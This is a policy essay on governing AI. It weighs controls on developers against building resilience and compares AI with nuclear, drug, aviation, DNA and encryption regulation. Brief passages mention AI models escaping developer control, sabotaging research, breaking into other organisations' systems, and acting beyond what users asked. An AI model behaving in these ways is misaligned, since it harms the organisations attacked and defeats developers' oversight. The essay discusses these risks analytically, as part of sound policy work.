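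Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train when it first appears, and the cost falls in proportion to the compute needed. The second column below shows what happens if methods improve sixfold a year. The third also assumes that hardware gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year, the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The fourth uses a real case from Bernardi and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

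| Years later | Better methods only | Better methods and cheaper hardware | At the GPT-3 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $167 million | $128 million | $316 million |
| 2 | $28 million | $16 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $4.6 million | $2.1 million | $32 million |

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from 1 to 50 because *k* differed so much across the three families. At a rate of 1, the cost would never fall, and at 50 it would be $8,000 after three years.

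The calculation also leaves out the two quickest ways to get a capability. One is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the security firm Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was distilled from two American ones. Its developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to Axios. The other is to download an open-weight model and pay nothing for training. Running one can be cheap too. A full-length attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

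After four to seven months, better methods alone would have cut the $1 billion cost only to between $350 million and $550 million. Criminals don't have that kind of money. They get a capable model within months because a company with a large budget trains one and publishes the weights. In the short run, the spread of a capability depends more on the choices of a few companies than on falling costs. That makes a short delay more practical than the comparison with uranium suggests, but several of the companies are Chinese, and American or British law can't make them wait.

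### Adaptation buffers

Toner accepts that control erodes and argues that, in the meantime, governments should make full use of the adaptation buffer, the period when defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do.

She suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while. Forecasts can bring its start forward, because defenders can start preparing before anyone has built the capability. For example, AI companies test how much their models help people with the steps towards a biological weapon. OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun.

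In 2026, Z.ai tried a very short buffer, releasing the weights of a later model, GLM-5.3, only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to learn what a model can do, but a hospital can't replace its computers in that time. The American government may get no warning of such releases, because its voluntary review of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

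Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she is pessimistic about our chances of coping.

### Preparing for cyberattacks

Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying experts to test the defenses of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies by attacking their systems with help from AI and reporting what they find. They also propose extending *bug bounties*, which are rewards for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies' products.

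Anthropic (2026) proposes a longer list of measures in the second part of its *Advanced AI Framework*. It wants the government to send engineers to water utilities, rural power companies and regional hospitals that can't afford their own. The engineers would first list all the equipment, install updates and take industrial controls off the public internet. Anthropic also wants the government to fund the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many flaw reports as it does now, each in under seven days, and to create a reserve of spare parts for the power grid and waterworks. The company sells AI that finds software flaws, so it could profit from some of this spending.

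Society needs better protection against cyberattacks. Hackers attacked more than 100 American water systems in July 2026 and reached some of the equipment through exposed controllers and modems, as Waqas (2026) reported for the website Hackread. Disconnecting those devices from the internet would help whether or not the attackers used AI.

The evidence that defenders can keep up is mixed. The best case is Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes part of the increase to the company's improved methods for directing the models and filtering out false alarms.

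Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fared worse. By May, they had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported. About five months into Project Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8% had been fixed, because people still had to check each one and coordinate the repair. In November there were 217 fixes, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. This count evidently omits repairs that partners made to their own products, since Mozilla alone had fixed more. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the shortage of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details.

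A patch can help attackers before users install it. The software industry usually keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update. But anyone can read the changes to an open-source program and work out what they fix. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from public Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. In December, attackers began exploiting flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, within 24 hours of their disclosure (Starks, 2026, *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR*).

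All this supports the objection that defence is slower than attack. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The best reply is that part of the delay is avoidable. Anthropic proposes legally binding update schedules for critical infrastructure and more research on AI that writes and tests patches. Neither would help much with a hospital machine whose manufacturer no longer issues updates, so the company also wants a public fund to replace old equipment.

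### Preparing for biological attacks

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a would-be bioterrorist needs materials, specialised equipment and skills that are hard to learn from a text, as well as information. Society has a chance to intervene as the attacker tries to acquire each of these. The best-known proposal is to require companies that sell custom-made DNA to check each sequence for known hazards and verify the customer. Anthropic would extend this requirement to makers of laboratory machines that print DNA.

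Other measures are meant for attacks that get past these checks. *Pathogen-agnostic surveillance* looks for any unusual disease instead of testing for a list of known ones, so it could detect a virus nobody has seen before. Toner and Anthropic propose stockpiles of protective equipment and faster ways to develop and mass-produce vaccines. Anthropic also proposes cleaner air in hospitals, schools and transit hubs. Most of these measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money wouldn't be wasted if AI turned out not to help terrorists.

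Anthropic says that surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build and can't be set up during a crisis. If biological capabilities spread as fast as hacking skills, a government that waited for a dangerous model to appear would have only months to prepare. Nobody knows whether they spread that fast, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other fields. But preparations that take years have to begin based on a forecast, so they are precautionary spending.

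Resilience also involves compulsion, though Kapoor and Narayanan say that, unlike restrictions on releases, it doesn't burden AI companies. DNA suppliers would have to screen orders, their honest customers would have to prove who they are, and water utilities would have to meet update deadlines. A screening law meets two parts of the three-part test for an extraordinary measure, because it acts before harm occurs and burdens people who haven't caused any. It is still much milder than a ban on open-weight models, and a legislature can pass it in the normal way.

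### Preparing for lost jobs

Controls on dangerous capabilities do little about unemployment, because a company that replaces its clerks with AI is using the product as intended. A pause would delay the job losses, but the usual remedies are retraining and income support.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose workforce training, stronger safety nets and possibly taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which they think AI has harmed. Alongside its safety proposals, Anthropic has published an Economic Policy Framework, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as covering how to prepare workers for AI's effects and share the financial gains broadly. Bernardi and colleagues note that compensation could in principle leave displaced workers better off than their old wages did, but warn that sudden mass job losses could cause political instability that would be harder to undo than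 the early stages of automation.

Retraining works only if somebody can predict which jobs will remain, and AI makes that unusually hard. Income support doesn't depend on that prediction. The United States has tried both through Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Besides paying for training, it offered some workers aged 50 and older a payment of half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one could get $5,000 a year.

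Administrators of a similar programme for AI would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, which is often unclear even to the employer. General unemployment insurance avoids this problem. It can also work as a conditional rule, as it already does in the United States, where benefits last longer in states where unemployment passes a set level. Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022 after Congress failed to renew it, so even a well-designed programme may not be available when people need it.

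### What preparation can't do

Bernardi and colleagues' three-step cycle relies on society surviving its mistakes and learning from them. They acknowledge that this may fail if AI creates risks faster than institutions can respond and some of the damage is permanent. A released virus, for example, spreads and evolves without further effort by the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that resilience includes reducing the chance of harm beforehand, as DNA screening does, but nobody can be sure that a defence against an unprecedented attack will work the first time.

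Preparation helps even less when a developer loses control of its own model. Toner excludes this risk from her argument, and Anthropic concedes that its plans for this risk are less mature than those for biological and cyber threats. The company suggests building the capacity to detect and shut down AI systems that escape their developers. Bernardi and colleagues also consider a slower loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human approval for the most serious decisions, as a 2023 bill in Congress would have done for launching nuclear weapons.

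Narayanan and Kapoor think defences against criminals will also stop misaligned models. The break-ins of 2026 partly support this view, because the models entered other organisations' systems, and better security there would have made that harder. But securing a power station doesn't prevent a model from sabotaging research at the company that developed the model. Only the developer, or someone with authority over it, can do much to prevent that.

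Governments have also neglected resilience for years. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires better ordinary policymaking, and they blame the neglect on the many points at which American institutions can block or delay a decision. The president alone can restrict AI companies, and they think people find such restrictions morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. They would rather repair the normal process, which would also help with every later technology, and they warn that governments that don't invest in resilience will end up imposing harsher and less effective controls. This is a good argument for trying to repair the process, but it is less helpful to a country where a dangerous model appears before the legislature has acted.

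### Whether the two approaches are rivals

Most of these writers want both some control of developers and some preparation of society. Toner supports delay to give society time to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept testing that gives defenders time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend *staged release*, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before everyone else. Anthropic's framework explicitly proposes both. Its first part would place duties on developers, including Anthropic itself. Its second part calls for public investment in defences, and taxpayers would bear much of the cost.

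A delay helps only if its benefits reach the people who need protection. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June, in addition to roughly 50 original partners. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, and nearly all of them had to rely on their software suppliers to find the flaws and on their own staff to install the updates.

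The approaches do conflict over open-weight models. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated and doesn't want companies to publish dangerous capabilities at all. A ban on open weights would lengthen the buffer wherever countries enforced it, but would also take cheap tools away from defenders who can't get or afford closed models.

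Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the conflict in their own programme. They divide resilience policies into four groups and think three of them would help however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, and practical measures such as early warning systems. The fourth group, which includes open releases and wide access to AI for defence, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue it cautiously for now and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open weights, because nobody can undo a release.

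## How other dangerous technologies were governed

Governments have handled dangerous technologies in very different ways. After 1945 the United States put nuclear energy under a state monopoly. It made drug and aircraft makers get permission before selling, left gene splicing largely to the scientists who had invented it, and tried to restrict encryption before mostly giving up. People expected serious harm in all five cases, so the size of the danger can't by itself explain how strict the rules were.

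### Nuclear energy

The U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do. The act created an Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. Once raw uranium had been mined, transferring more than a small quantity required a licence. Congress admitted in the act that nobody could yet tell how civilian nuclear power would affect society, and it expected to revise the law.

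The United States ended its government monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954 because of the Cold War, which had also been the reason for the monopoly. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010), historians at the agency that now regulates reactors, explain that officials feared Britain and the Soviet Union would overtake America in civilian nuclear power. The monopoly did not end because reactors had proved safe.

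Private companies could now own reactors under licence. A company first needed a construction permit, which the commission granted if the plans gave "reasonable assurance" of safety. It then needed an operating licence, which the commission granted once the finished plant met the requirements. Nobody knew enough to write general standards. Engineers were unsure, for example, how long steel would last inside a reactor. The commission's staff therefore judged each application separately, and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gave a second opinion. Its chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

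The commission also had to promote nuclear power, which affected its judgment. When a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, the outside experts had reservations, but the commission granted the permit. The reactor had a partial meltdown in 1966, though it harmed nobody. Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not both promote and regulate the industry. In 1974 Congress gave the regulatory work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

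The US government is again trying to approve reactors faster. In *Executive Order 14300* (2025), the White House told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. In November 2026 the commission announced a rule that limits reviews by its outside experts to novel or safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

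Governments needed a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare those members' records with material they can weigh and measure. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. This method wouldn't work for an AI model's weights, because a thief can copy them without removing anything.

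India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb. Even so, nine countries are thought to have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan stress that this took great effort, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They grant that the regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years. One reason is that a bomb still needs about as much uranium as it ever did. AI capabilities, by contrast, keep getting cheaper.

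### Medicines

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid and sold it as a syrup, killing more than 100 people. The next year Congress required drug makers to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine. But an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time.

One of these applications, in 1960, was for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Germany. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, didn't trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more, as Global Health NOW recounts. The company withdrew its application after doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of affected babies worldwide at more than 10,000.

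The existing law had kept thalidomide off the American market, yet Congress tightened it in 1962. According to the FDA, companies could no longer sell a new drug until the agency had actively approved it, and they had to report side effects afterwards. They also had to prove that their drugs worked, a requirement that had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence behind many medicines, and according to another FDA history, the scandal gave Congress the opportunity to make major changes.

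The old law had a serious gap because its rule about sales didn't protect people who took a drug before approval. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide that way, in what the company treated as a clinical trial, so Congress gave the FDA more control over trials as well.

Drug makers are fairly easy to regulate because they need factories and because most patients get their medicines through doctors and pharmacists, who also need licences. A company can't make much money from a prescription drug that pharmacies won't stock.

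### Civil aviation

The United States began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The industry had asked for regulation because it couldn't sell many tickets while the public thought flying was dangerous.

An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for each design, and each aeroplane then needs its own certificate. The maker of a large airliner must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked, which it can test with volunteers. It must also show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't test that directly, but they can calculate it. If two systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

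Certification can still go wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system that could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the American regulator, which grounded the model for 20 months after the crashes.

A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It has been fully independent since 1975 and can't write rules or punish anyone. Its independence matters because the regulator that approved an aircraft may have helped cause the accident. The board publishes its findings, so airlines around the world can learn from one company's crash. By contrast, the public had to rely on the companies' own accounts of most of the AI break-ins of 2026.

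### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s, biologists could splice genes from one species into another, producing *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so Berg put off further experiments.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to self-copying DNA, and the other combined self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses. No government ordered the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

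Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. In its summary statement, the conference recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk and were stricter at first. A few experiments had to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of this research in America, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, as well as levels of biological containment. The second biological level required scientists to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, so safety didn't depend entirely on physical containment. Legislators proposed various laws, but none passed.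 The institutes could stop funding anyone who broke the guidelines.

The rules loosened as researchers gained experience. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that when the institutes revised the rules in December 1978, they suggested that people who wanted special precautions should now bear the burden of proof. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated in the United States. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

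Berg and Singer had helped organise the Asilomar meeting, so they had a reason to judge it favourably. An article posted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that the meeting's main legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Still, Asilomar is the clearest historical example of a short delay that led to better evidence and then to weaker rules. Most of that evidence came from experiments under containment, and little came from the pause itself.

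AI companies would find such a pause much harder to keep. Berg and his colleagues were mostly academics, with no investors waiting for a product. They depended on the same funders and would have been the first to catch a dangerous germ. The danger also turned out to be small, so nobody found out whether the guidelines would have contained a serious one.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages. Until 1996 it classified encryption software as a munition, and it limited the length of the keys in exported products. A common limit in the early 1990s was 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper has 65,536 times as many to try with a 56-bit key as with a 40-bit one. But computers kept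 getting faster, and by 1998 a purpose-built machine could break a 56-bit key in less than three days. Laws that identify dangerous AI models by a fixed amount of training compute will also need regular updates.

The government tried to control encryption at home too. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the government with a copy of every key. A computer scientist found a flaw in it the next year, and later proposals to store keys with approved companies also failed. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, point out that foreign companies already sold encryption, so the export controls cost American firms business without keeping the technology from anybody. All three writers campaign for encryption, but *A Milestone in Encryption Control* also finds that the plan to store keys ended because of the likely damage to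 the American technology industry.

The courts added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech, because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review their decision. The rules were also rather odd, since they let Bernstein export his program printed in a book but not on a floppy disk.

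The court withdrew this ruling that September so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government changed its rules before the hearing, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption to private customers in most countries without a licence, usually after a single review, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). Programmers could post open-source code online if they notified the government. Some controls remained, including those on sales to seven countries accused of supporting terrorism.

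Of the five regimes, this one came closest to meeting all three parts of Kapoor and Narayanan's test for an extraordinary measure. It restricted honest programmers in order to hinder criminals and spies who might use their work. Its legal basis was also unusual, because President Clinton kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency after the main export control statute expired in 1994.

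Once encryption code or an open-weight model is published, nobody can take it back. But encryption mostly protects its users, and it doesn't break into other people's computers by itself. Police who can't read a message can also still seize a phone or bug a room.

### What predicts strict control

Five features might explain why some of these regimes were stricter or lasted longer than others. The judgements below are rough. AI has two rows because training a frontier model is very different from copying an open-weight one.

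| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Few actors | Narrow use | Irreversible harm | Tests that measure safety | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Strong | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Strict and lasting |
| Medicines | Partly | Fairly few | Yes | Yes | Good | Strict and lasting |
| Airliners | Strong | Very few | Yes | Yes | Good | Strict and lasting |
| Recombinant DNA | Weak | At first | No | Feared | None at first | Strict, then relaxed |
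| Encryption | None | No | No | Partly | None | Mostly abandoned |
| AI: training a frontier model | Chips | About ten developers | No | Possible | Weak | Unsettled |
| AI: copying an open-weight model | None | No | No | Possible | Weak | Unsettled |

People feared irreversible harm in nearly all of these cases, so it doesn't distinguish them very well. That fear helps explain why governments wanted control, but whether they kept it seems to depend more on whether they could find the people involved and make them obey. Past deaths also matter, though the table has no column for them. Drug and aviation rules became stricter after disasters, and the DNA guidelines became weaker when none occurred. Five famous cases can't prove any of this, and someone who started with guns or pesticides might choose different features to compare.

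On the number of actors, frontier AI is close to aviation. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, lists large models from Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Thinking Machines and Meta that appeared or were about to appear between April and July 2026. Adding OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Z.ai gives nine developers, and a stricter or looser definition of the frontier would change the number by a few. A regulator could easily write to all of them. But four of the nine are Chinese, and they are not far behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

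Control is much harder once somebody publishes a model's weights, because users can then remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to evaluate a new drug. If a regulator took that long to review a closed model, an open-weight model of similar ability might well come out before the review ended. Holding back the closed model could slow imitators that rely on distillation, but nobody knows by how much.

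AI is also hard to test. A test can show that a model is able to hack into a company network, but if the model fails, the reason may only be that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, know what load a wing has to bear and can test the wing under that load.

### Whether prior approval would be normal for AI

Governments ordinarily require medicines and airliners to be approved before sale. Advocates of licensing conclude that requiring approval for AI wouldn't be exceptional either, and that AI companies have grown used to working without it. Opponents answer that a medicine or an airliner is a defined product with agreed tests, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or software.

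History weakens the case for waiting for agreed tests before requiring approval. America licensed its first private reactors before anyone could write general standards for them. Many drug studies before 1962 were poor, and companies had a much stronger reason to run good ones once they needed proof to get a drug approved. A government that waits for agreed tests may therefore wait a long time. But without clear standards, officials have to rely on their own judgement, and the Atomic Energy Commission's judgement favoured the nuclear industry it was promoting. The Ninth Circuit saw the opposite danger in the encryption rules, which gave officials so much discretion that they could suppress whatever they disliked.

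The comparison with electricity is more convincing. There are codes for wiring, standards for toasters and licences for nuclear power stations, but no agency approves electricity for everything people might do with it. Software is regulated in much the same way. An autopilot program has to meet aviation standards, but a video game written in the same programming language doesn't. On this model, an AI system that reads X-rays would need medical approval, and one that drives lorries would have to satisfy the road safety regulator.

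Lawmakers eventually took a similar approach to instructions for making bombs. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Rules about how AI is used work well for hospitals and haulage firms, which regulators can find and penalize. They work less well against criminals, who won't apply for permission to use AI for hacking. They also work less well for AI agents, which, unlike electricity, can do things their users never asked for.

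Medicines are used somewhat more broadly than the objection assumes, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA has never reviewed. Instead of testing a model for every possible use, an AI regulator could check for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, skill at hacking and attempts to escape human control, and leave everything else to the rules for each use. That would be much less work than showing that a model is safe in general, though it would miss any danger that wasn't on the list.

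Unlike a pill, a model can also gain new abilities after approval, when somebody connects it to new tools or trains it further. A regulator would have to decide which changes required a new review. Aviation regulators already do this, but airliner designs change slowly, while AI developers release new versions every few months.

Aircraft are also easier to withdraw from use than some AI models. When the 737 MAX proved dangerous, regulators could locate and ground every aircraft. The developer of a closed model can similarly withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. If American companies obeyed a licensing law and foreign developers of open-weight models ignored it, the law would restrict the models that are easiest to withdraw but fail to restrict those that can't be withdrawn.

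## What regulation has cost and prevented

Congress's 1962 drug law is one of the most closely studied cases of prior approval, and an economist who measured its early effects concluded that it did patients more harm than good. Studies of other rules have found effects ranging from large losses to modest gains. Few cover AI, because most AI rules are too recent to have produced much data.

### New medicines after 1962

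From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimates how much of this fall the law caused. The number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation accounted for the earlier drop and implied that, without the law, the number would have recovered to about 41 a year, about 25 more than the actual figure.

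In a rough comparison, America introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71, so a worldwide shortage of good ideas can't explain the whole fall in new American drugs.

Losing these drugs would not matter much if they didn't work. Peltzman assumed that doctors would give up on a useless drug within four years, but the drugs launched just before the law had the same market share, 8.3%, after four years as after one. Hospitals were more sceptical at first, and many had expert committees to choose their drugs. The new drugs took 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories after a year, compared with 14% elsewhere. After four years the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, which suggests that hospitals came to accept the drugs. Peltzman concluded that the law saved patients very little money on useless drugs and cost them $330–400 million a year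 in benefits from good drugs that never appeared. This was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on prescriptions.

His equation rests on only 15 yearly observations. More seriously, the calculation leaves out safety, so it doesn't count any deaths or injuries the law prevented. Thalidomide would not add to that count, because the older law had already kept it off the American market.

### Apps after Europe's privacy law

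The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would have been popular. From these figures, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually get 32% less benefit from apps.

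The GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so Google's store had no unaffected apps to compare with the others. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) looked at Apple's store instead. The number of apps there fell by about a tenth in the quarters after the law, but it had been falling almost as fast before. The researchers think the main cause of the drop in Google's store was Google's removal of outdated apps, which it had announced in December 2017. In one day, more than a month before the law took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps.

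The law probably did some damage. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But Google's clean-up makes it very hard to say how much of the total loss the law caused.

Apple later restricted the tracking of its users for targeted advertising while Google did not, which allowed a cleaner comparison. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, found that fewer new apps appeared at first but the total soon recovered. Users' reviews changed little. The result shows that a sharp fall in the first few months can be temporary, but the GDPR may still have done lasting harm, because Apple's rule was narrower and came without the GDPR's paperwork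 or fines.

### The French threshold

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of the payroll. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of companies that innovate dips just below this threshold. Companies usually innovate more when their export markets grow, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow past the threshold.

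Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. In an earlier version of the paper, they translate a nearly identical figure into a fall in yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 50 years, that slower growth would leave the country about 5% poorer than it would otherwise have been. The dip below the threshold is good evidence that the rules discourage some companies, but the national figure depends on a model of how companies grow. The harm was confined to minor improvements, and companies that crossed the threshold anyway tended to do so with more ambitious innovations.

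These labour rules have little in common with safety tests, but AI laws also have thresholds. A developer planning a model that needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train could get below a limit of 10^25 by using about a sixth less text. If the duties above the limit were expensive, some developers might do this, and the result would be slightly weaker models without any safety checks.

### When testing pays

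A coronary stent is a small tube that holds open a heart artery. Between 2004 and 2013, companies had to show that a stent was safe before selling it in the European Union. American regulators also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large clinical trial. European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, compared with 11 for American doctors, and they got new ones ten months earlier.

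This resembles Peltzman's story so far, but *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) also finds a benefit from testing. Some stents already on sale in Europe were still in American trials. As the trials went on, European hospitals used these stents more, and their use became steadier. Neither happened with stents that weren't in trials, so doctors evidently valued the information. Grennan and Town estimate that the American requirements were close to the best possible and that Europe could have gained 3 to 7% by requiring more testing. They also estimate that Europe's benefit from stents would have been 6.4% lower if the United States had required as little testing as Europe did, because Europe was already benefiting from American trials.

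European hospitals learned almost nothing about a stent by using it, because nobody systematically recorded how patients with each type fared. This casts doubt on Peltzman's assumption that four years of use reveals what a drug is worth. It also weakens Thierer's argument that people learn about new technology by trial and error, since that learning requires somebody to record the errors. Grennan and Town estimate that if doctors learned as much from monitoring after sale as from trials, at no extra cost, the gain would be 15 to 18%. However, they studied one product and one kind of rule. Both regions required stents to be safe, so comparing them can't measure the value of safety rules.

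The case for testing is weaker for familiar, less dangerous devices. The FDA puts medical devices in three classes. The highest generally requires clinical evidence, the middle one usually requires proof that a device is equivalent to an existing one, and the lowest generally requires only registration. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not moved. When 12 types moved from the highest class to the middle one, patents and applications to sell new devices rose by at least 140%, and deaths and other serious harms did not rise significantly. When other types moved to the lowest class, prices of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32% and serious harms declined.

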